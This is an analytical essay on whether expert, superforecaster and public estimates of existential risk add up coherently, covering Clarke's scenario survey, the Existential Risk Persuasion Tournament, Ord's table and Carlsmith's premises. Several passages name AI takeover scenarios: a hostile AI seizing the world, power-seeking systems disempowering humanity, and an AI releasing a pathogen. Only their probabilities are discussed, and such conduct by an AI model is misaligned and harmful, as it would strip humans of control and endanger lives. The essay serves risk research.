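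The definitions probably matter too. Clarke's team defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, and meant this to be about as bad as Bensinger's "drastically less" valuable future. The organiser who noticed the mismatch suspected that some respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as only extinction. Bensinger's wording could also include a wonderful future that falls far short of an even better one. One of his respondents was unsure whether to count this and gave a compromise answer. If people understood the questions in these ways, the question about any AI catastrophe was not the broader of the two, and they could coherently give it a lower answer.

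Clarke's team used a definition that was extremely broad in one respect. A reader commented under the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that the definition seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented, had anyone built one. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. Respondents who did include them had a reason to give a higher probability, so this ambiguity can't explain the low answers.

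The answer format may have pushed the two surveys' results in opposite directions. Bensinger let people write in any number. Clarke's team offered a list of 33 options, starting at 0.0001%, of which 14 were below 10% and only two above 90%. In *Lessons learned running the Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke explains that people reason poorly about very small probabilities and that a list helps. But a list with so many low options suggests that low answers are normal. Bensinger's respondents may have known that he considered the risk high, because he had recently argued so on a public forum.

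Naming a cause can also raise estimates, but in Grace's surveys it seems to have added only three or four points to the mean. The different mix of people is the only explanation supported by numbers, and it accounts for 5 to 12 of the 17 points. The wording and the answer format could easily account for the rest. To separate their effects, someone would have to put both questions, in both formats, to random halves of one group.

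Clarke's team also asked the same respondents for the probability of an AI catastrophe within the next 50 years. The mean was 12% and the median 5%, both lower than the corresponding figures for a catastrophe at any time, as they should be. It separately asked for the risk if people in communities especially concerned with the long-term future did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median was 25%, higher than the 10% for the total, but this is not an error because the estimate is for a different and presumably more dangerous world.

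### Dividing a catastrophe among scenarios

Clarke's team then asked respondents to assume that an AI catastrophe had happened and to give the probability of each of these scenarios:

- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence.
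- AI makes a war between humans possible or worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- People deliberately misuse AI.
- Something else happens.

The five named scenarios had medians between 10% and 12.5%, and "something else" had a median of 20%. These add up to at most 82.5%, but medians need not add up to 100%. The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "something else", so they add up to between 100% and 115%.

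The separate medians for the first three scenarios, which all involve misaligned AI, add up to no more than 37.5%. When the organisers instead added up each person's answers for these scenarios and then took the median, they got 50%. A reader who had only the separate medians would be misled into concluding that specialists expect most AI catastrophes to come from something other than misalignment.

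The organisers' summary doesn't state whether each person's answers had to add up to 100%. A newsletter summary posted under the LessWrong copy says respondents were asked to "allocate probabilities across" the scenarios, which suggests that the answers did have to. But the organisers told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the means for different scenarios come from partly different people. Those means could add up to more than 100% even if the figures from everyone who answered all six questions added up to 100%.

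Overlap between the scenarios could also explain a sum above 100%. The organisers worded the scenarios to remove some of it. The misuse scenario, for example, excluded misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI, and the third scenario excluded cases where either of the first two also occurred. But if two countries at war hand their weapons over to AI systems, which then turn on everyone, the catastrophe still fits both the war scenario and the one about influence-seeking systems. Clarke writes that several respondents "(correctly) pointed out" that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive. Test respondents had disagreed about whether they should be mutually exclusive, and more than once a tester asked the team to undo a change that the previous tester had suggested.

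It is unclear how people dealt with catastrophes that fit more than one scenario. Some may have counted them twice, and others may have picked the more important cause. The effect on the averages was probably small, since a sum of 115% would mean an average of only 1.15 scenarios per catastrophe. The effect matters more when comparing individual figures, because one person could count a war under war and another could count the same war under misalignment.

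Respondents may also have been biased towards giving each option an equal share. With six options, an equal share is 16.7%, and the means for all five named scenarios were within two points of that. The three misalignment scenarios made up half the list and received a median of exactly half the probability. But few respondents spread their answers evenly. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Strong but opposing opinions can average out to nearly equal shares without any bias. However, respondents rated their own confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and people this unsure may well be influenced by how the list is divided.

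The specialists were better at remembering what the list left out than the people in Fischhoff's fault-tree experiments. Their estimates for "something else" had a higher mean and median than those for any named scenario, and some respondents described possibilities that nobody had yet written about publicly.

Multiplying the mean total of 23% by the 50% for misalignment gives an 11.5% probability of an existential catastrophe through misaligned AI, but this works only if optimists and pessimists divide the risk in the same way. Suppose one person gives a total of 40% and puts 80% of it on misalignment, and another gives 6% and puts 20% of it there. The mean total is 23% and the mean share is 50%, but the mean probability of a catastrophe through misalignment is 16.6%. Only the three organisers could do this calculation person by person, because they promised respondents that nobody else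 would see the raw answers.

The difference between actual and stand-alone probabilities also affects how the survey's results can be interpreted. In the survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the first scenario, the sudden takeover by a single AI system, since they began working in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett note that these respondents may find a sudden takeover no less plausible than before, and may only have become more worried that something else will happen first.

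Scott Alexander, who had access to the unpublished full paper, reports in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) that estimates of the total risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%. He adds that people in government and policy gave somewhat more probability to war and misuse, while technical people gave more to failures of optimisation, with differences of roughly 10% against 15%. The balance between routes in such a survey therefore depends partly on how many people from each group the organisers invite.

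### A total larger than the sum of its parts

An older survey did ask for both routes and a total, though for human extinction from any cause. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, collected estimates from participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. These were the median probabilities of extinction before 2100:

| Cause | Median |
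|---|---|
| Weapons based on molecular nanotechnology | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| All wars | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |
| Sum of the above | 16.58% |
| Overall risk of extinction | 19% |

The survey also listed nuclear wars separately, with a median of 1%. The table leaves them out because they are already part of "all wars". Including them would raise the sum of the routes to 17.58%, which is still smaller than the total.

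This is the opposite of what support theory predicts for exclusive routes, although Sandberg and Bostrom say "unpacking bias" might have affected the answers. The obvious explanation is that they deliberately left the list incomplete. Participants suggested many other dangers, including a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroids, physics experiments and threats nobody has thought of yet. If the figures came from one person, the missing causes would have a probability of at least 2.4%, and more if the listed causes overlap. A war fought with nanotechnology weapons, for instance, would count under two headings.

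The figures are medians, however, so they can't show how much probability any participant gave to unlisted causes. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Counting those as zeros could lower the medians for the separate causes but not raise them, so the true gap might be larger. The survey included the questions needed to check whether each participant's estimates were coherent, but readers can't do this because the report plots the individual answers to each question without showing which came from the same person.

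### Two surveys from 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and attendees did not have to give probabilities for separate causes, so there are no route-level probabilities to compare with the totals.

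The answers can't be divided between extinction and disempowerment, so two people who both answered 25% could expect quite different futures. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence.

The survey also asked whether different dangers should get more or fewer resources than the field gives them now. Attendees strongly favoured more work on people using AI to seize power, and slightly favoured less on takeover by misaligned AI. Because the question was about changes from current levels, these answers don't imply that attendees think a human takeover is more likely. One attendee explained that their answers focused on the problems that seemed most neglected.

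The Delphi study of 272 experts has the opposite limitation, because it gives probabilities for 24 risks but no overall probability of catastrophe. Its documentation is also inconsistent about whether the risks overlap. A supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the categories as designed to be mutually exclusive, but according to a footnote in the main text, two of the most serious ones, weapons and dangerous capabilities, overlap in practice. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong to both.

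The experts' averages cannot be probabilities of mutually exclusive events, because they add up to at least 120%, even assuming that governments and companies take sensible, affordable precautions.

The experts' average estimates for individual risks cannot be turned into a total probability of catastrophe. Assuming existing practices continue, the highest average for any one risk is 21.5%, and the total could be that low if the other catastrophes happened only alongside that one. If the 18 risks with averages of at least 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. The study's organisers think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, which would make the total lower than if they were independent, but they did not ask the experts how strong the correlation is.

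## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its public surveys

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had four months, whereas most surveys about human extinction take a few minutes. The same people estimated the probability of disaster from several separate causes and from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, later released the individual forecasts.

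### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks very seriously.

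According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), forecasters first answered alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In later stages, superforecasters and experts could read and debate each other's arguments. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

Paying people for correct forecasts of extinction is impossible, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the most accurate predictors scored highest. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Neither the scoring nor the prizes rewarded forecasters for making their answers consistent with one another. Someone who predicted every group median perfectly could still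 have given numbers that didn't add up, because a group's median answers to related questions can be inconsistent.

Neither group persuaded the other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts stayed more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-run questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so their track records don't settle who is right.

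The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. It defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so a few thousand people could survive an "extinction", as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out. By these definitions, any extinction by 2100 would also involve a catastrophe. If no more than 10% of the people alive at the start of any five-year period died during it, well over a billion people would be left in 2100, even with no births.

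The group medians are consistent with this rule. For every cause, both groups' median for extinction was lower than their median for catastrophe. The medians for AI and nuclear weapons also rise from 2030 to 2050 to 2100. Both groups' medians were higher for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity than for one that kills more than 10%. The superforecasters' medians for engineered pathogens, for example, were 4% and 0.8%, and the biorisk experts' were 10.25% and 3%.

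### Adding up the causes

The medians for 2100 come from several publications by the Forecasting Research Institute. Hadshar and the institute's staff give the figures for AI and the superforecasters' totals. The institute gives the figures for nuclear weapons in a separate article, and Williams gives those for pathogens. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, also by the institute, gives the experts' totals.

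| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Sum | 7.93% | 23.85% | 0.47% | 4.56% |
| Stated total | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

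The table leaves out asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters. The superforecasters gave them a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.0043% chance of causing extinction, so adding them would barely change the sums.

The experts' probabilities for the separate causes of catastrophe add up to more than their total. The other three sums are less than their totals, and the superforecasters' sum for extinction is less than half the total. Hadshar notes that forecasters estimated the total independently, so the institute didn't calculate it from the separate causes.

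The superforecasters' shortfall is even larger for earlier dates. They put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2050 at 0.3%, but their estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and natural disasters add up to only 0.04%. The institute asked about pathogens only for 2100, and the superforecasters' estimates for the two kinds of pathogen add up to about 0.012%. Even if all of that risk fell before 2050, the sum for all these causes would be less than a fifth of the total.

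### Why the experts' catastrophes exceed their total

More than one of the causes could produce a catastrophe. For example, a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity in 2040 and a pandemic could kill another tenth in 2070. If the four causes were independent, the experts' medians would imply a total of 22.1%, rather than their sum of 23.85%. This overlap would account for nearly half of the sum's excess over 20%.

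One catastrophe can also have two causes. When forecasters discussed how AI might kill a large part of humanity, they mentioned nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The nuclear question covered any deaths that would probably not have happened without nuclear weapons, including deaths from a nuclear winter. A nuclear war started by an AI system would count as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one. The experts' sum is about 1.2 times their total, so the two are consistent if the experts expected an average of 1.2 causes per catastrophe, which is quite plausible.

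The experts' column also combines answers from different groups. The figures for AI come from about 30 AI experts, those for nuclear weapons from 13 nuclear experts and those for pathogens from 7 biorisk experts. About 70 experts of all kinds seem to have answered the question about total extinction risk. If specialists worry more about their own subject than other experts do, adding up the specialists' medians gives too high a total. There is little sign of this for nuclear catastrophe, where nuclear experts and other experts both gave a median of 8%, but for nuclear extinction the nuclear experts gave 0.55% and the others 0.19%.

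The pathogen figures are the weakest in the table. The organisers worried that public discussion of how to cause a deadly pandemic might inspire someone to try, so they put these questions in short surveys before and after the tournament, with no debate or written explanations. Of the 14 biorisk experts who completed the first survey, only seven completed the second, which supplied the figures above.

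With so many innocent explanations available, an excess of four points is poor evidence that any expert gave incoherent answers.

### Why the sums for extinction fall short

Unlike a catastrophe, extinction can happen only once, and any double counting would raise the sums instead of lowering them.

An obvious explanation is that the tournament left out some causes. It had no questions about catastrophe or extinction through climate change, conventional war or a technology nobody has thought of yet. To make up the difference, the superforecasters would have to put about 0.53% on extinction through the omitted causes, which is more than they put on AI.

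This is hard to reconcile with their figures for catastrophe, where the missing causes would need a total probability of only about 1.07%. The two gaps imply that about half of catastrophes from missing causes would end in extinction, or about 40% allowing for independent overlap between the causes. For AI, which the superforecasters considered by far the most likely cause of extinction, the same ratio is only 18%. Perhaps they thought catastrophes from unknown technologies would be exceptionally likely to end in extinction, but another explanation seems more likely.

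Medians are the best candidate, because the answers were extremely spread out. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (2024), Grilo analysed the individual forecasts of experts and superforecasters together and converted them to risks per year. He left out forecasts of exactly zero. Comparing medians with means shows how much the choice of average matters:

| Extinction risk per year, all forecasters | Median | Mean |
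|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0129% | 0.120% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.0013% | 0.021% |
| Natural disasters | 0.0001% | 0.008% |
| Sum | 0.014% | 0.149% |
| Stated total | 0.029% | 0.165% |

The medians for the three causes add up to half the median total, while the means add up to nine-tenths of the mean total. Both columns summarize nearly the same forecasts, between 157 and 163 for each question. Much of the shortfall in the medians therefore comes from the way medians work rather than from missing causes.

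The means leave only about 0.016% a year for pathogens and everything else. If the mean for pathogens were as high as the mean for nuclear weapons, the causes would add up to slightly more than the total, even before counting climate change or anything unforeseen. So the direction of the mismatch could depend on a figure that isn't in Grilo's table. The mean total is also almost six times the median, so the means reflect the most worried forecasters more than the typical one.

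One of Grilo's results comes closer to describing individuals. The geometric mean of the forecasts for AI extinction is 40% of the geometric mean for total extinction. If the same people answered both questions, this equals the geometric mean of their individual ratios, so a typical forecaster put AI at roughly 40% of the total.

The tournament's extinction forecasts show no clear sign of the excess that support theory predicts. Forecasters who work on a question for months may be less likely to make the mistake, or using medians may hide it.

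### Checking individual forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib* contains the anonymised forecasts and the code for the original analysis, so anyone can check the individual answers for contradictions. Grilo used the forecasts to measure disagreement but did not count how many people contradicted themselves.

Grilo's figures allow a partial check of coherence. If no forecaster gives a single cause a higher risk than their total, the forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons and natural disasters must each be no higher than those for the total at every percentile. All the percentiles Grilo reports meet this condition. At the 95th percentile, for instance, the annual risk is 0.593% for AI and 0.857% in total.

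The forecasts of zero pass a similar test. Five forecasters, all of them superforecasters, gave extinction from any cause a probability of exactly zero. To be coherent, they also had to give zero to every individual cause. Six superforecasters gave zero to AI, eight to nuclear weapons and six to natural disasters, so the counts are high enough for all five to have done this. Coherent forecasts can still be poor ones, and Grilo calls these unreasonable because no one can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, though he supposes that people meant an extremely small number.

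Passing these tests doesn't prove that every forecaster's estimates were coherent. A full check would compare each forecaster's total with their highest estimate for any single cause and with the sum of their estimates for all causes.

Even this could give false alarms, because a forecaster might have raised their probability for AI in September without revising a total they entered in July. The mismatch may show only that they lacked time to update both. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, complaining that persuasion "seemed to be spread too thinly over 59 questions". Forecasters who struggled to keep up with the arguments may also have left some of their numbers out of date.

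### A conditional question without a cause

After the tournament, the institute asked forecasters to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world just as deeply. The median estimates were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Hadshar compares these answers with the same groups' earlier figures for extinction through AI, 0.225% and 2%, and concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate if they assume AGI.

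But according to Hadshar's note, the later question asked only about "human extinction" and didn't mention a cause, so taken literally it also covers nuclear war and asteroids. The right comparison would then be with the stated totals, which were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. On that reading, the assumption of AGI didn't change either group's estimate.

Most people probably understood that the question was about AI, since it began by mentioning AI, but a few who included other causes could still have raised the median. The difference between 0.225% and 1% therefore combines the effects of assuming AGI and of omitting the words "caused by AI", and the published medians aren't enough to separate the two.

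If everyone did mean extinction through AI, a coherent respondent's probability of AI extinction must be at least their probability of AGI by 2070 multiplied by their probability of extinction if it arrives. Someone who answers 0.225% for AI extinction and 1% for extinction if AGI arrives can't give AGI by 2070 more than 22.5%. With the AI experts' answers of 2% and 6%, the limit is 33%. Astral Codex Ten estimates from the tournament's results that forecasters put AGI by 2100 at roughly 80%, though under a different definition, based on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say it had arrived. To be coherent, a typical superforecaster would have to place most of that probability after 2070 or consider the later survey's definition much harder to meet.

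### Overall risk and the ways to get there

The forecasts about disease show a different kind of mismatch. Compared with superforecasters, biorisk experts gave more than twice the probability to an engineered pathogen killing over 1% of humanity by 2100. When the institute asked about particular ways such a disaster might begin, the experts were not consistently more worried:

| Expected number of events by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
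|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escape that kills over 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Biological weapon that kills over 1,000 people | 2 | 3.4 |
| Biological weapon that kills over 100,000 people | 0.19 | 0 |

The figures for weapons add the medians for attacks by states and by other groups. (An expected number can be a fraction. If experts later judge that an outbreak has a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory, it counts as 0.3 events.)

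Williams suggests that one or both groups may not be connecting their overall estimates with their estimates for the separate pathways. She adds that the experts may also be thinking of pathways the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system that deliberately releases a pathogen.

The experts' zero looks especially odd beside their 10.25% for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. But the deadlines are 50 years apart, and the experts may expect the dangerous technology to arrive after 2050. Some may also have given the most likely number of attacks, which could well be zero, instead of an average over possible futures. A person who sees a 20% chance of one attack and otherwise expects none should answer 0.2, but could easily answer 0. These explanations don't rule out Williams's suspicion, and testing it requires looking at each expert's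 answers.

### The public and the one-in-X question

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The smaller group of 478 who judged nuclear weapons gave medians of 2% for extinction and 10% for catastrophe. The extinction medians for AI and nuclear weapons add up to 4%, which leaves one percentage point of the 5% total for all other causes.

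In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute asked for the chance in another form. People first read ten examples of other probabilities, including these:

- 1 in 2 that a coin lands on tails
- 1 in 300,000 that a person dies from lightning at some point in their life
- 1 in 10 million that a random newborn becomes US president

They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for human extinction and other risks. The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction through AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the percentage answers.

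Coherence doesn't help to choose between the two sets of answers, because the risk from AI is smaller than the total risk in both. It is two-fifths of the total in percentages and half in the one-in-X format. But the totals themselves are very different. The first gives extinction by 2100 a 1 in 20 chance, while the second makes it less likely than a random newborn becoming president.

The institute changed at least two things at once, the examples and the answer format:

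| | Percentage answers | One-in-X answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the examples | 5% | Not tested |
| With the examples | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

The examples might largely explain the low estimates. They make tiny probabilities look like normal answers and give people something to compare extinction with. The median of 1 in 15 million is slightly lower than the probability given in the example about becoming president, so people may have decided that extinction is a little less likely than that and picked a number to match.

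The format could matter just as much. To give 1 in 15 million as a percentage, a respondent has to type 0.0000067%, and many people will settle for 1%. In a one-in-X answer, they can cut the probability by a factor of ten just by adding a zero. One reader commented under the institute's announcement that people usually see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages for things like elections.

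Testing the two missing combinations of answer format and examples would separate their effects. Another reader suggested giving one group the same examples as percentages, with 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the presidency. A second group would answer in the one-in-X format after seeing only fairly common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five or a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. If the format is responsible, the first group should stay near 5% and the second should give far lower answers. If the examples are responsible, the results should be reversed.

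Even a complete experiment might not reveal what people believe, because someone who has never thought about the probability of extinction may have only a vague feeling that it is unlikely. They may then give whatever number seems small on the scale they are shown. Both 5% and 1 in 15 million could express that same feeling, with no more definite belief behind either.

### Do percentages inflate expert answers too?

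The reader who first drew attention to the result under the announcement argued that it could undermine the experts' figures as well. If AI experts also start from the range between 1% and 99%, a median of 3% may mean little more than "very unlikely". The reader accepted that the format would probably affect experts and superforecasters less than the public, but pointed out that with a gap of six orders of magnitude, even a much smaller effect could be large. If a change of format lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, and the well-known disagreement between them would disappear.

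An employee of the institute, speaking only for himself, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought the effect probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

The forecasts give him some support. Answering in percentages, superforecasters put the risk of AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, and AI experts put it at 0.02%. The public's median forecasts for nuclear extinction were 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, which suggests that many people were choosing among small whole numbers. Superforecasters gave 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.074% for the same dates. The percentage format didn't prevent them from giving tiny answers, although it could still have pushed those answers up.

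Participants may also have been influenced by other people's earlier estimates, which the organisers listed beside the questions. Four of the seven estimates listed for AI were exactly 5%.

Katja Grace has answered the same objection to her surveys of AI researchers. She argues that people who believe the risk is minute would write 0% or 1%. She also points out that the objection rests entirely on one unreplicated result, and that people who have thought more about the subject give similar or higher numbers.

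The point about replication is fair, but her first argument is weaker. The median answer among graduates was 5% before the follow-up survey produced 1 in 15 million. Unless the second answer is the distorted one, ordinary people do write 5% for risks they consider tiny. AI researchers are more comfortable with numbers, but nobody has tested them in both formats.

The higher answers from people who have thought more about the risk don't show that reflection raises estimates, because people who find the risk worrying are more likely to keep thinking about it. Those answers do make it less likely that the 5% comes only from people who have never considered the question. The superforecasters are a partial counterexample, since they spent months on these questions and gave much lower answers than the experts.

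Public estimates vary a lot between surveys. Rethink Priorities (2024) mentions an American survey with a median estimate of about 15% for extinction through AI by 2100, more than seven times the figure from the institute's graduates. In its own survey, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years rather than give numbers, so the answers show which dangers come to mind but not how likely people think they are.

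The answer format also affects whether the estimates for separate causes add up to the estimate for the total. If the format multiplies every answer by the same amount, the ratio between the sum of the causes and the total stays the same. But if people round every tiny probability up to 1%, five causes that each seem to have a one in a million chance will add up to 5%, while the total, at five in a million, will also become 1%. The answer format therefore matters to anyone who adds up separate estimates of very small risks, even if they don't care about the exact level of the total.

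### Later studies of routes and totals

The institute later worked with the Open Nuclear Network on a survey of nuclear risk that asked participants for a total probability and then had them divide it among conflicts. Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports that participants considered a conflict between Russia and NATO the most likely source of a nuclear catastrophe, with a 26% chance of being the source if one happens. Because participants assumed a catastrophe when comparing conflicts, the results don't show whether their estimates would have added up to a larger total if they had judged each conflict separately.

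The totals from that survey don't fit easily with those from the tournament. The survey's superforecasters gave a median probability of 1% to a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045. In the tournament, superforecasters gave 1.83% to nuclear weapons killing more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. The second event is far more extreme but got the higher probability. The five extra years are unlikely to explain this, because the tournament's median rose from 0.5% for 2030 to 1.83% for 2050, and a steady rise would put it at about 1.5% for 2045. The two groups weren't the same people and answered at different times, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves. The experts' medians were 5% in the later survey and 3.4% in the tournament, so the less extreme event got the higher probability, as it should.

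McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, took another approach. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to generate 75 questions about events that would change people's minds about AI risk. Forecasters can connect each event to their total by estimating the risk if it happens and the risk if it doesn't:

total = P(event) × risk if it happens + P(no event) × risk if it doesn't.

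Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Their total risk of catastrophe must be 3% + 1.4%, or 4.4%. If they have already said 8%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. McCaslin and colleagues were looking for informative questions, but the same four numbers from one person would also reveal any contradiction.

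## Totals assembled from published parts and steps

Almost any mismatch between group medians can be explained without assuming that any one person was inconsistent. That is harder when one person publishes both the parts and the total, as the philosopher Toby Ord did in *The Precipice* (2020). Other people have calculated totals by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, which creates different problems.

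### Toby Ord's table

Ord estimated the chance that each of eleven dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) discuss most of these estimates with him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* gives the rest. The sum, and the total if the risks are independent, are calculated from his estimates.

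| Danger | Ord's estimate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
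| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% |
| Exploding star | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% |
| Sum | 1 in 5.3 | 19.0% |
| Total if the risks are independent | 1 in 5.6 | 17.8% |
| Ord's stated total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

Wiblin remarks in the interview that the separate risks add up to 1 in 6, but their sum is slightly higher. Whether they should match depends on what each row means. Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come later, and that can happen only once. If each row is the chance that a danger causes the catastrophe before any other does, the rows must add up to the total, and their sum is 2.3 points too high. If the rows are stand-alone probabilities and the dangers are independent, the total should be 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6.

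Neither gap is evidence of an error, because Ord meant his figures only as orders of magnitude. Lowering his AI estimate from 10% to 7.7% would close even the larger gap. His book also discusses how separate risks combine into a total. *A Critique of The Precipice*, by four participants in a training exercise, calls that discussion mathematically "very solid" but objects that the probabilities rest on intuition.

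Ambiguity about what the rows cover is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that "unaligned AI" could cover only systems that pursue their own aims, or could also include people misusing AI. If the row excludes misuse and no other row covers misuse, the rows should add up to less than the total.

Some of Ord's other figures differ from those in the table because they measure different things. He thinks wars between great powers effectively add more than a percentage point of existential risk, while the table gives nuclear war only 0.1%. Such a war could also make a catastrophe from AI or an engineered disease more likely, which the table would count under AI or disease. Aird (2020), in a database of published estimates, interprets Ord as saying that total risk would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower in a century without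 climate change, which can be far more than the 0.1% in the table. Adding these effects to the table would count some catastrophes twice. Ord's total of 1 in 6 also allows for people responding to the dangers, and he puts it at 1 in 3 if humanity mostly keeps ignoring them.

In the interview, Ord divided his AI estimate into two steps. He gave a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Multiplying the two gives his 10% estimate.

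### Joseph Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used six premises to estimate the risk from one route by 2070. The route involves AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what power would let them do. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, and Carlsmith reported their median estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each percentage below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

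| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
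| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his 5% estimate to cover scenarios in which power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe but not all of his premises hold. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He left out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as those in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. If the probabilities he gave his premises are right, their product is therefore a minimum for his total risk from AI.

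In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the premises. Small increases in the premises are enough to double their product, since raising each 65% to 75%, each 80% to 92% and each 40% to 46% would bring it to 10.4%. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he wrote that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

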